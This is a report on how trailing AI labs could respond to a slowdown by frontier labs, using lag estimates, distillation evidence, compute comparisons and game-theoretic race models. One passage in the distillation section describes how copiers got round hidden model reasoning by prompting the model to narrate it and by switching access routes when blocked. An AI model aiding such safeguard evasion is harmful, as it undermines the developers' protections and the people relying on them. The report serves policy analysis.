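# How AI labs that trail the frontier would respond if the leaders slowed down

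## Who leads, who follows, and what counts as slowing down?

A handful of companies, usually called labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a larger number build similar models some months later. In 2026, people at the leading labs began to argue publicly for slowing down so that safety work and the rest of society could catch up with what the models can do. Whether a slowdown would help depends heavily on whether the trailing labs also slow down, keep their pace or try to overtake.

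If a lab stops and its nearest rival, six months behind, does not, the rival will have an equally strong model half a year later. From then on, the rival decides how fast the technology moves and how carefully anyone tests it. The lab that stopped has given the world six extra months at most, and has lost customers, income and influence over what comes next. If its rivals slow down too, the world could gain much more time.

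The frontier here means the most capable models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. A leader's lead over a follower is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A slowdown is a deliberate cut in the speed at which a lab develops more capable models, and a pause is a slowdown to zero. A unilateral slowdown binds only the lab that makes it. "Pacing", the industry's favoured word in 2026, means holding progress to a speed that safety work can match.

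### Three groups of companies

The leading labs in late 2026 are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes GPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as "largely a contest among just three companies", referring to these three.

The fast followers trail the leaders by months and are trying to close the gap. The American ones are Meta, which makes the Muse models, and xAI, which makes Grok. China has many more. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (the maker of GLM) are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others also maintain their own model families, and Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machines.

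The last group consists of large firms, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, that have other priorities. They could fund their own frontier models, but they earn their money from other businesses and can buy or license what they need from a leading lab.

The boundaries between these groups are not clear-cut. Google would belong in the last group if labs were grouped by income, but it counts as a leading lab because of where its models stand now. That position is not guaranteed, and Google was not among the six labs that Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, listed near the top of its index in July. Meta makes its money from advertising, but it released four Muse Spark models in five months, which suggests it wants to catch up. Amazon also trains models, and the distinction between it and Meta is mostly a judgement about how hard each is trying to reach the frontier, which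 could be out of date within a year.

xAI is the oddest case. It is now part of the rocket company SpaceX and trades as SpaceXAI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it trained its Grok 4.5 model on the same computing capacity that it leases to Anthropic and Google, so two of the labs it is chasing are also its tenants. Some of the Chinese followers have equally unlikely parents. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026 with a model that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

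### How far behind the followers are

A follower's lag has to be inferred from test scores. Testers give every model the same tasks, combine the results into a single score, and find when the frontier first reached the follower's current score. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that pools many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score in November 2025, so Kimi was about five months behind. That estimate is uncertain, because the margin of error on Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

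The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimates how far a model trails the frontier using a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The testers choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving each of five fields equal weight. CAISI (2026) used this method to put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of two months.

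Most of that disagreement seems to come from whether the test tasks are public. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek's model got 90% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 96%. On a set of tasks that CAISI had kept private, which involve rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. The pattern extends beyond DeepSeek. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the results on private tests deserve more weight.

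The latest estimates mostly put Chinese and open-weight models four to nine months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in cyber capabilities (finding and exploiting software flaws) in October 2026. It also lists a lag of about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI's general index showed open-weight models trailing by an average of only four months between January and May. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and pointed to American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of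 a stronger one.

A single release can make the gap seem to vanish. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Kimi had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one public ranking of text models. Yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Percentages can also mislead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance difference at about 3 percent, but a few points near the top of a test may represent many months of work.

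Meta and xAI moved closer to the leaders in the summer. The strongest version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), published on 2 September. That matched Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, so Meta's lag was a little under three months. By then, Anthropic's best model scored 66. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given xAI's Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with an OpenAI model and one point below Fable 5, which puts xAI's lag at roughly two months. Both estimates are dated, and Gul's account of competition at the frontier in late November includes neither company. A lag in months means little for the large firms with other priorities, because a firm that licenses a leader's model has it on the day it signs.

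All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Labs also keep some frontier models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April, so the true leads are probably somewhat longer than the published ones. Even a lead of a few months is useful. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the gap in cyber capabilities as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the institute's estimate of this gap has shrunk from between six and ten months to between four and seven.

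### What a leader can slow, and how a follower can answer

"Slowing down" can mean slowing at least four activities, some much more visible to rivals than others. A lab can slow its research, the search for better methods. It can delay large training runs, the months-long computations that turn methods and data into a new model. It can limit internal use, where its own staff use the newest model, often to build the next one. Or it can hold back public release.

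Everyone notices when an expected release doesn't come. Outsiders can see data centres being built, but not what runs inside them. They learn about research through publications, gossip and people who change jobs, usually late and in fragments. They can see almost nothing of how a lab uses its own models internally. They know that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026 because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

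A lab that withholds its models may be accelerating. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a leading lab could reserve its strongest models for itself or selected customers, which would deprive followers of outputs to train on, and could use those models to speed up its own research. Outsiders would see no new public releases whether the leader was accelerating or pausing, so a follower that can't tell which has some reason to assume the leader is accelerating.

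Slowing down, as Grace (2022) describes it in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, can mean moving more slowly overall, halting particular kinds of work until someone can show that they are safe, or shifting effort away from the more dangerous work. A lab that made only the last change would keep all its staff and computers busy, and its rivals might not notice the change.

Followers can slow equally, slow partly, continue unchanged or speed up. Suppose the follower is *L* months behind and both labs have been moving at the same pace. If the leader slows to *s* times that pace and the follower moves at *f* times it, the follower catches up after *L* / (*f* − *s*) months, provided *f* is larger than *s*. If the follower slows equally, the lead stays the same. If a leader that is six months ahead pauses completely, a follower that continues unchanged catches up in six months, and one that drops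 to half speed catches up in twelve. A follower that speeds up by half catches up in four months, and if it keeps that pace for another eight, the frontier is where it would have been if nobody had paused.

### The prisoner's dilemma, and doubts about it

Explanations of why a follower would do anything other than continue usually use terms from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing course alone.

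Grace sets out a simple arms race to show how this works. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who ends up with more weapons than the other takes the other's ten units. With two labs in place of two armies, and "continue" in place of "build", the payoffs are as follows, the leader's first:

| | Follower slows | Follower continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader slows** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **Leader continues** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

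If the follower slows, the leader gets 9 by continuing and 0 by slowing. If the follower continues, the leader gets −1 by continuing and −10 by slowing. The follower faces the same payoffs, so each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get −1, although both would have got 0 if both had slowed.

Grace objects that this is the wrong game if what the players are building might destroy them both. Suppose that whenever anyone builds, there is a 50% chance, which is Grace's figure, that everybody loses everything. A player who builds alone then has an expected payoff of −1, two players who both build get −6 each, and a player who holds back while the other builds gets −10. Each player's best response is now to copy the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

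The same rules give the values of *p* at which a lab's best choice changes. Continuing against a rival who slows is worth 9 − 20*p*, which beats slowing only if *p* is below 45%. Continuing against a rival who continues is worth −1 − 10*p*, which beats −10 only if *p* is below 90%. Grace says she made the numbers up, so the thresholds are not estimates. But they show how the outcome can depend on the two labs disagreeing about *p*, which the single table leaves out. If the leader believes the chance of disaster is 60% and the follower believes it is 10%, the follower continues whatever the leader does. The leader would slow if the follower did, but it can see that the follower won't, so it continues too.

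Grace also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and found cases where racing is a mistake even against a rival that puts all its effort into speed. In one case, where half of a lab's safety work carries over to its rival, the lab does best to put everything into safety and give up its chance of being first. It is better off if the rival wins with some safety than if it wins itself with very little. This result depends on rivals using the safety work, which is far from certain.

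When Grace wrote, people who worried about AI mostly dismissed slowing it down as hopeless or extreme. By 2023 the case against a unilateral slowdown had become more specific. It held that a careful lab can use up its lead only once. If the lab slows early, it delays dangerous AI slightly but falls behind, and it has no lead left to use when the danger is close and extra months are worth most. On this view, all the leading labs should hold their positions and slow together at that point. Sceptics answered that other labs might not catch up so reliably, because they learn a good deal from the leader's large projects, and that a leading lab that shut itself down over safety would change the politics of AI.

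Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in the summer of 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to pace development, and that OpenAI had paused model training after a security breach. The signatories accept that competitive pressure keeps any one lab from slowing down alone, which is the reasoning in the table above. But the table assumes that both players are equally likely to win the prize and that each can continue at will. A follower starts from behind, and some of its speed may come from the lab that is about to stop.

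## Can a follower keep advancing when the leader stops?

A follower makes some of its progress with less effort by using work the leader has already done. The larger this share of its progress, the more the follower will slow when the leader stops, regardless of what its managers want. Nobody has measured the share well, and plausible guesses lead to very different predictions of how much the follower would slow.

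### Ideas and people

Some of the spillover comes through publication. Every follower starts from the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as it grows, and from modern language models built on the Transformer design, both of which Google and OpenAI developed.

Even a lab that publishes almost nothing shows its rivals what is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), several labs followed within months, some of them using several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In both cases, the followers had little public information about the methods but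 knew that the result was possible.

A leader that stops will produce no more such proofs. Its earlier ones will keep helping followers for a while, because a follower needs time to work out what the leader did and then perhaps three months to train a new model using it.

Researchers who change jobs can bring knowledge that a lab's releases don't reveal, including what failed. But they move to the leading labs as well as away from them. Some have left OpenAI for the French lab Mistral AI, but early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, according to Epoch AI. Chinese researchers also go to the United States because they get more computing power there, Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Job moves therefore probably help Meta and xAI more than they help the Chinese labs.

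### Copying the leader's models

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, takes little data. Four billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax, another Chinese lab, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed for a given level of general ability several times over. The evidence is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used. Smaller models also benefit less from distillation. R1 scores 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scores 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%.

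A follower can also use the leader's model for its own research. The clearest example is MiniMax. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI state in their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that the company used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write, analyse and refine its internal software.

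The agencies mainly accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models, extracting billions of tokens from them since late 2024. They write that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came out the month after Fable 5, so if the agencies are right, a follower can turn a leader's newest model into training data within weeks.

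Leading labs usually hide a model's full reasoning, partly to make copying harder. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes one way around this, in which the copiers ask the model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. When a lab blocked one route to its models, the copiers switched automatically to another.

The leading labs have made similar accusations. Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reports. OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

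The accusers have interests of their own. In May, Anthropic argued that a commanding American lead in 2028 depended on tighter chip controls and on disrupting distillation, both of which would hurt its competitors. The agencies' chronology is also flawed. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 didn't come out until August. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

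Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. Beijing had already accused American firms of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). If Beijing is right, some of the spillover goes from Chinese labs to American ones.

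It seems safe to conclude that Chinese labs have distilled American models on a large scale, but it is much less clear how much this helped them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Twenty-eight million exchanges might account for most of a model's strengths, or for a modest improvement in its coding.

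### What a follower has to supply itself

A follower still needs its own computing power (compute), data and engineers. Distilled answers supply only part of the data. Reasoning models also learn by trial and error on large collections of practice tasks, and a follower probably has to build the systems for this and run the training itself. A follower that copies still has to find out what works. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

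The Chinese labs are weakest in compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considered whether labs could make up a tenfold compute gap by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. It doubts that they would invent faster, because testing ideas also takes compute. Copying helps them, but labs with more compute copy them too. Distillation most clearly favours the labs with less compute, but probably by less than a factor of ten. If it made their compute go three times as far, for example, they would still be at a roughly threefold disadvantage.

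Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, they used satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers could draw, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there.

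Their 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites they found are likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

The 7% figure compares single sites, so it is a poor measure of the gap between the two countries. Wang puts America's total compute at roughly seven times China's. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five to one. Chinese labs can also rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. China looks further behind in new supply. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia and think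 it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

None of this applies to the American followers. xAI's parent company owns Colossus 2, and Meta's Prometheus site has also held the record for size, according to Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres. If Anthropic paused and gave up the computers it leases from xAI, xAI would gain extra capacity.

### An illustrative catch-up

A small calculation shows how much depends on what a follower can do alone. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Measure capability in months of the leader's normal progress, so that the leader normally moves at speed 1, and suppose that the follower's speed is

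*a* + *c* × gap

Here *a* is the follower's speed when it has nobody to copy. The gap is how many months it is behind the leader, and *c* is how much each month of gap adds to its speed, since a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Let *c* be 0.1 per month.

While the leader moves normally, the gap settles at (1 − *a*) / *c* months, where the follower's speed is also 1. If the leader then stops, the follower catches up after ln(1/*a*) / *c* months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

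| Follower's own speed (*a*) | Usual gap | If the leader stops | Frontier's speed after that | If the leader halves its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 months | Follower overtakes after about 5 months | 60% of the old speed | Follower overtakes after about 16 months |
| 0.2 | 8 months | Follower overtakes after about 16 months | 20% of the old speed | Gap settles at 3 months |
| 0 | 10 months | Follower never overtakes | No movement | Gap settles at 5 months |

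In the top row, a follower that could keep up full speed without the leader would close the four-month gap in four months, and the pause would add no further delay after that. A follower that depends partly on the leader takes a month longer to close the gap and then moves more slowly. After a year, the frontier is only about four months beyond the point where the leader stopped. That is a delay of eight months, twice the original lead, and it is still growing.

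The last column may be more useful to a leader deciding what to do. The leader can slow to any speed above *a* and stay in first place, although its lead will shrink. If it were confident that its followers had an *a* of 0.2, it could halve its speed indefinitely and stay three months ahead.

These results assume that all the labs worth copying slow down together. A leader that stopped alone would get much less protection from the followers' dependence on copying. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google continued, followers could still copy OpenAI and Google. Even a follower that was ten months behind and made no progress without copying would keep advancing at the old pace and pass Anthropic's models after ten months.

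### Can a lab that copies take the lead?

*America First*, an essay written after Kimi K3's release, suggests that if Chinese progress tracks American progress, slowing the American labs might slow everyone without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and calls for a new measurement of how much of each release by a lab outside the United States depends on the public capabilities of American models. This dependence is roughly the part of a follower's speed that *a* leaves out in the calculation above.

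The best Chinese models have trailed the American ones by a few months since early 2025. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats such a steady lag as better evidence of a distillation cycle than of independent innovation. A steady lag does suggest that something ties the followers to the leader, but it can't show how fast they would advance without that tie. For example, three different pairs of values for *a* and *c* all produce a lag of seven months. If *a* is 0.65 and *c* is 0.05, the follower overtakes a stopped leader in under nine months. If *a* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, overtaking takes twelve months. If *a* is zero and *c* is about 0.14, the follower never overtakes.

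Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that abilities gained through distillation may not hold up as methods of detecting and blocking it improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection and blocking could well make it harder for a follower to keep up with a leader that is still advancing. They are less of a threat if the leader has stopped, since the follower keeps whatever it has already extracted.

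There is good evidence that *a* is above zero. DeepSeek developed its own methods, including a training technique called GRPO and a more efficient way for a model to handle long texts, called MLA. *America First* concedes that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that American labs now use. A shortage of compute may even encourage this kind of work, because a lab with smaller training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

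In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that this came only five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. Zhipu can't have distilled Mythos through an ordinary public account, because Mythos had no public accounts. That is some evidence that Zhipu made this progress independently, but it is weakened by the agencies' advisory, which reports that Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year.

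Distillation could also, in principle, produce a model that is better all round than any of the models it copies. The agencies say that Chinese labs try to take the best capabilities of each American model, so a lab might learn coding from one and mathematics from another. This would give the lab a modest lead, but it would then have to find the next improvement itself.

If all the leaders stopped, the Chinese labs would probably keep making substantial progress, but noticeably more slowly. The argument that followers depend on copying the leaders is much weaker for Meta and xAI, because they have the compute to run their own experiments and were only two or three months behind in the summer.

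### Followers that automate their own research

So far, *a* has been fixed. It could rise if AI systems take over AI research, and this is the best argument that followers could lead. Suppose a leader builds three generations of models, using each to help build the next. A follower that gets access to the third can use it to build a fourth, without having paid for the first two.

Automated AI research is no longer far-fetched. An August review of the evidence by the think tank IFP describes an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. The company's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, while a simple forecast by the research group METR has AI doing more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. Evidence of a general speed-up was mixed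 when IFP wrote. Anthropic's tests pointed to a steeper trend since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's tests did not.

If a leader stops training new models but keeps selling its current ones, followers can still use them to speed up their own work. In the example with an eight-month gap, if using them raises the follower's own speed from 0.2 to 0.4, the follower overtakes the leader after 11 months instead of 16, and the frontier then moves twice as fast as it would have without them. The leader could withdraw the models, but it would lose the income from them, and it couldn't recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

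Compute also limits how much a follower can gain from automated research. An automated researcher needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments, so a lab with ten times the compute can run many more of them. Epoch AI therefore expects automation to widen the gap between compute-rich and compute-poor labs, even if the compute gap itself stays the same. But that forecast assumes that the compute-rich labs are using their chips for research. Once they stop, automation can only help a follower, because the relevant comparison is with what the follower could do before. The risk is greatest with followers that have plenty of chips, which again are the American ones.

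A leader can try to keep its best models away from rivals, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But if it also stops training, the secret becomes less valuable each month because followers are approaching the same capability by other means. A follower could also steal a model and gain the leader's full capability at once.

### Does a leader that resumes regain its lead?

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* places the truth somewhere between two simple pictures of what happens when a lab resumes after a pause. In the first, the lab continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a year's pause leaves it a year behind its original path. In the second, chips and methods have improved during the pause, and the lab quickly jumps to where it would have been anyway. This stored-up potential for rapid progress is called an overhang.

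If the leader pauses for a year, it resumes about four months behind the follower with an *a* of 0.6. If the leader then continues at its old rate and learns nothing from its rival, it needs about ten months to catch up. If it copies as readily as the follower did, it needs about seven. If it can jump straight to where it would have been without the pause, it is immediately eight months ahead, a bigger lead than it had before. But that jump would also undo the delay and introduce a year's worth of new capabilities in a very short time.

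With an *a* of 0.2, the leader stays ahead throughout. After a year's pause, its lead has shrunk from eight months to one. Once it resumes at its old rate, it needs nearly six months to rebuild the lead to four months.

In both cases the leader eventually comes out ahead because the example assumes that pausing doesn't affect its underlying strengths. A real pause might weaken them. AI Impacts lists several ways in which progress feeds further progress: strong models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and speed up research. A paused lab would lose some of these advantages, and the lab that overtook it would gain them. The paused lab would also lack recent practice, and a very large training run goes better if the lab did one a tenth of the size the year before.

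Growth in computing power would favour the leader if it kept building data centres through the pause. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it more than triples in a year, so the leader could return with far more computing power than it had when it stopped. It would need investors willing to keep paying for construction while its models weren't improving.

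How much of its lead the leader kept would also depend on what it paused. A lab that only delays releases still learns from its training runs and may lose no ground. One that stops large training runs but continues its research could return with a year of untested ideas, some of which would work. A lab that stopped both would lose the most ground, so the pauses that best protect a lead are those in which most of the work continues out of public view.

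## What do models of AI races predict?

A follower that could keep advancing on its own still has to decide whether to. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this decision with games in which labs weigh the profit from moving faster against the risk of a disaster that would ruin them all. In the most detailed of these games, a follower goes at full speed until it catches up with the leader, and only then has a reason to slow down. Whether it does depends mainly on how large the danger is and how soon each lab can see what the other is doing.

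### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how the wish to be first can erode safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

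Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore lets the leader win only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader lowers its safety to that level to avoid being overtaken. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4, it accepts a 60% chance.

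Adding teams raises the risk in most versions of this model. Better information about capabilities usually raises it too, although *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that learning about rivals can raise or lower it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models rival states and finds that the follower's distance from the leader also matters. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is close behind will cut corners for a chance to win. By that logic, Meta and xAI, which were two or three months behind in the summer, should be more tempted to take risks than a lab that is a year behind. But companies presumably mind losing to each other less than hostile states do.

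*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the bleakest model. Its two players both believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will dominate the other completely. A catastrophe would hit both equally, whoever caused it, so the risk doesn't change either player's preference for being first, and both hurry. This reasoning is weaker if a lab can make a catastrophe less likely by holding back, a possibility central to the models that followed in 2026.

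### When a leader waits for its follower

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Each picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go), and its capability *A* is the total of its past speeds. Safety research raises a threshold at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the chance per unit of time) stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

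Until then, a firm earns profit at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *B* is its rival's capability. α measures how much the firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. In the model, α is larger than β, firms discount future profit at a rate *r*, and development costs nothing.

When both firms are exactly at the threshold, a firm that drops from full speed to *g*, the speed of safety research, gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth and escapes the hazard. If its rival will race regardless, slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α. If the rival will slow down too, the firm recovers (1 − *g*)β, because the rival's progress no longer reduces its profit as quickly. Slowing together is worthwhile once the hazard reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β).

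These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = ½ | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both race, and they can't keep to the threshold for good |
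| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing is possible, and racing at all times is not |

A leader's expectations about its follower matter most in the middle region, where both firms would prefer to pace but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

Even in the pacing equilibrium, the follower keeps racing when the leader slows down, until the two are level. The leader chooses when to pause, and may first go some way past the threshold. Once the firms are level, and if they are not too far above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up and then advance only as fast as safety does.

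The follower has good reasons to catch up quickly. Doing so raises its profit and adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. If it caught up slowly, the leader would have to wait longer for the gap to close and would be less willing to wait at all.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader exactly at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and a follower at 0.10. They set α to 2, β to 1, *r* to 3 and *g* to ½, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9, in the middle region. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and its total payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. Racing all along would have given it 0.3448, so the leader doesn't wait for a rival that will never slow down.

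The same formulas give the leader a payoff of 0.3699 if the follower does slow down when it catches up. Waiting therefore lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5% if the follower keeps racing and raises it by about 7% if the follower slows down. If the leader can immediately see what the follower does and respond, waiting is the better choice as long as the leader thinks the chance of cooperation is at least about 17%.

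A bigger lead makes waiting less attractive for the leader. With these numbers, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead does better by racing forever than by waiting, even if it is certain that the follower would eventually cooperate. The leader would lose too much profit while the gap closed. This conflicts with the common idea that a lab with a long lead is best placed to give some of it up.

Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if safety has fallen far enough behind, the leader keeps racing, because the pause would have to be too long and models already above the threshold would stay dangerous throughout it.

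These results apply to firms that respond only to their current positions. Firms that also respond to past conduct can threaten to race forever after any breach. If the hazard isn't too high, that threat can hold two tied firms to the threshold, provided that each gains at least as much from pacing as from racing.

### Hidden models and slow news

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability immediately. Real labs use AI models internally before releasing them, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a delay *L* between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can notice, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing in response.

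Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay, and above the upper one it can withstand any delay. Between the two cutoffs, how long a delay pacing can withstand depends heavily on the hazard. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers as before, pacing holds as long as the delay *L* is below about 0.61, a little over half the average time before a race ends in disaster. With a hazard of 0.6, *L* must be below about 0.09, roughly a twentieth of the average time before disaster at that hazard.

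Labs could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example of such an evaluator. This would help most in the middle region. Where labs believe the danger is small, they would only see more clearly that everyone is racing.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models two equal firms that can stop but never restart, and that may be slow to learn that the other has stopped. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If the news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. If the news is faster but still imperfect, each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

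The outcome also depends on trust. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, both race to disaster, even if both would have been willing to stop. With moderate trust, quicker news can make things worse for a while, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. This removes the equilibrium in which both stop immediately.

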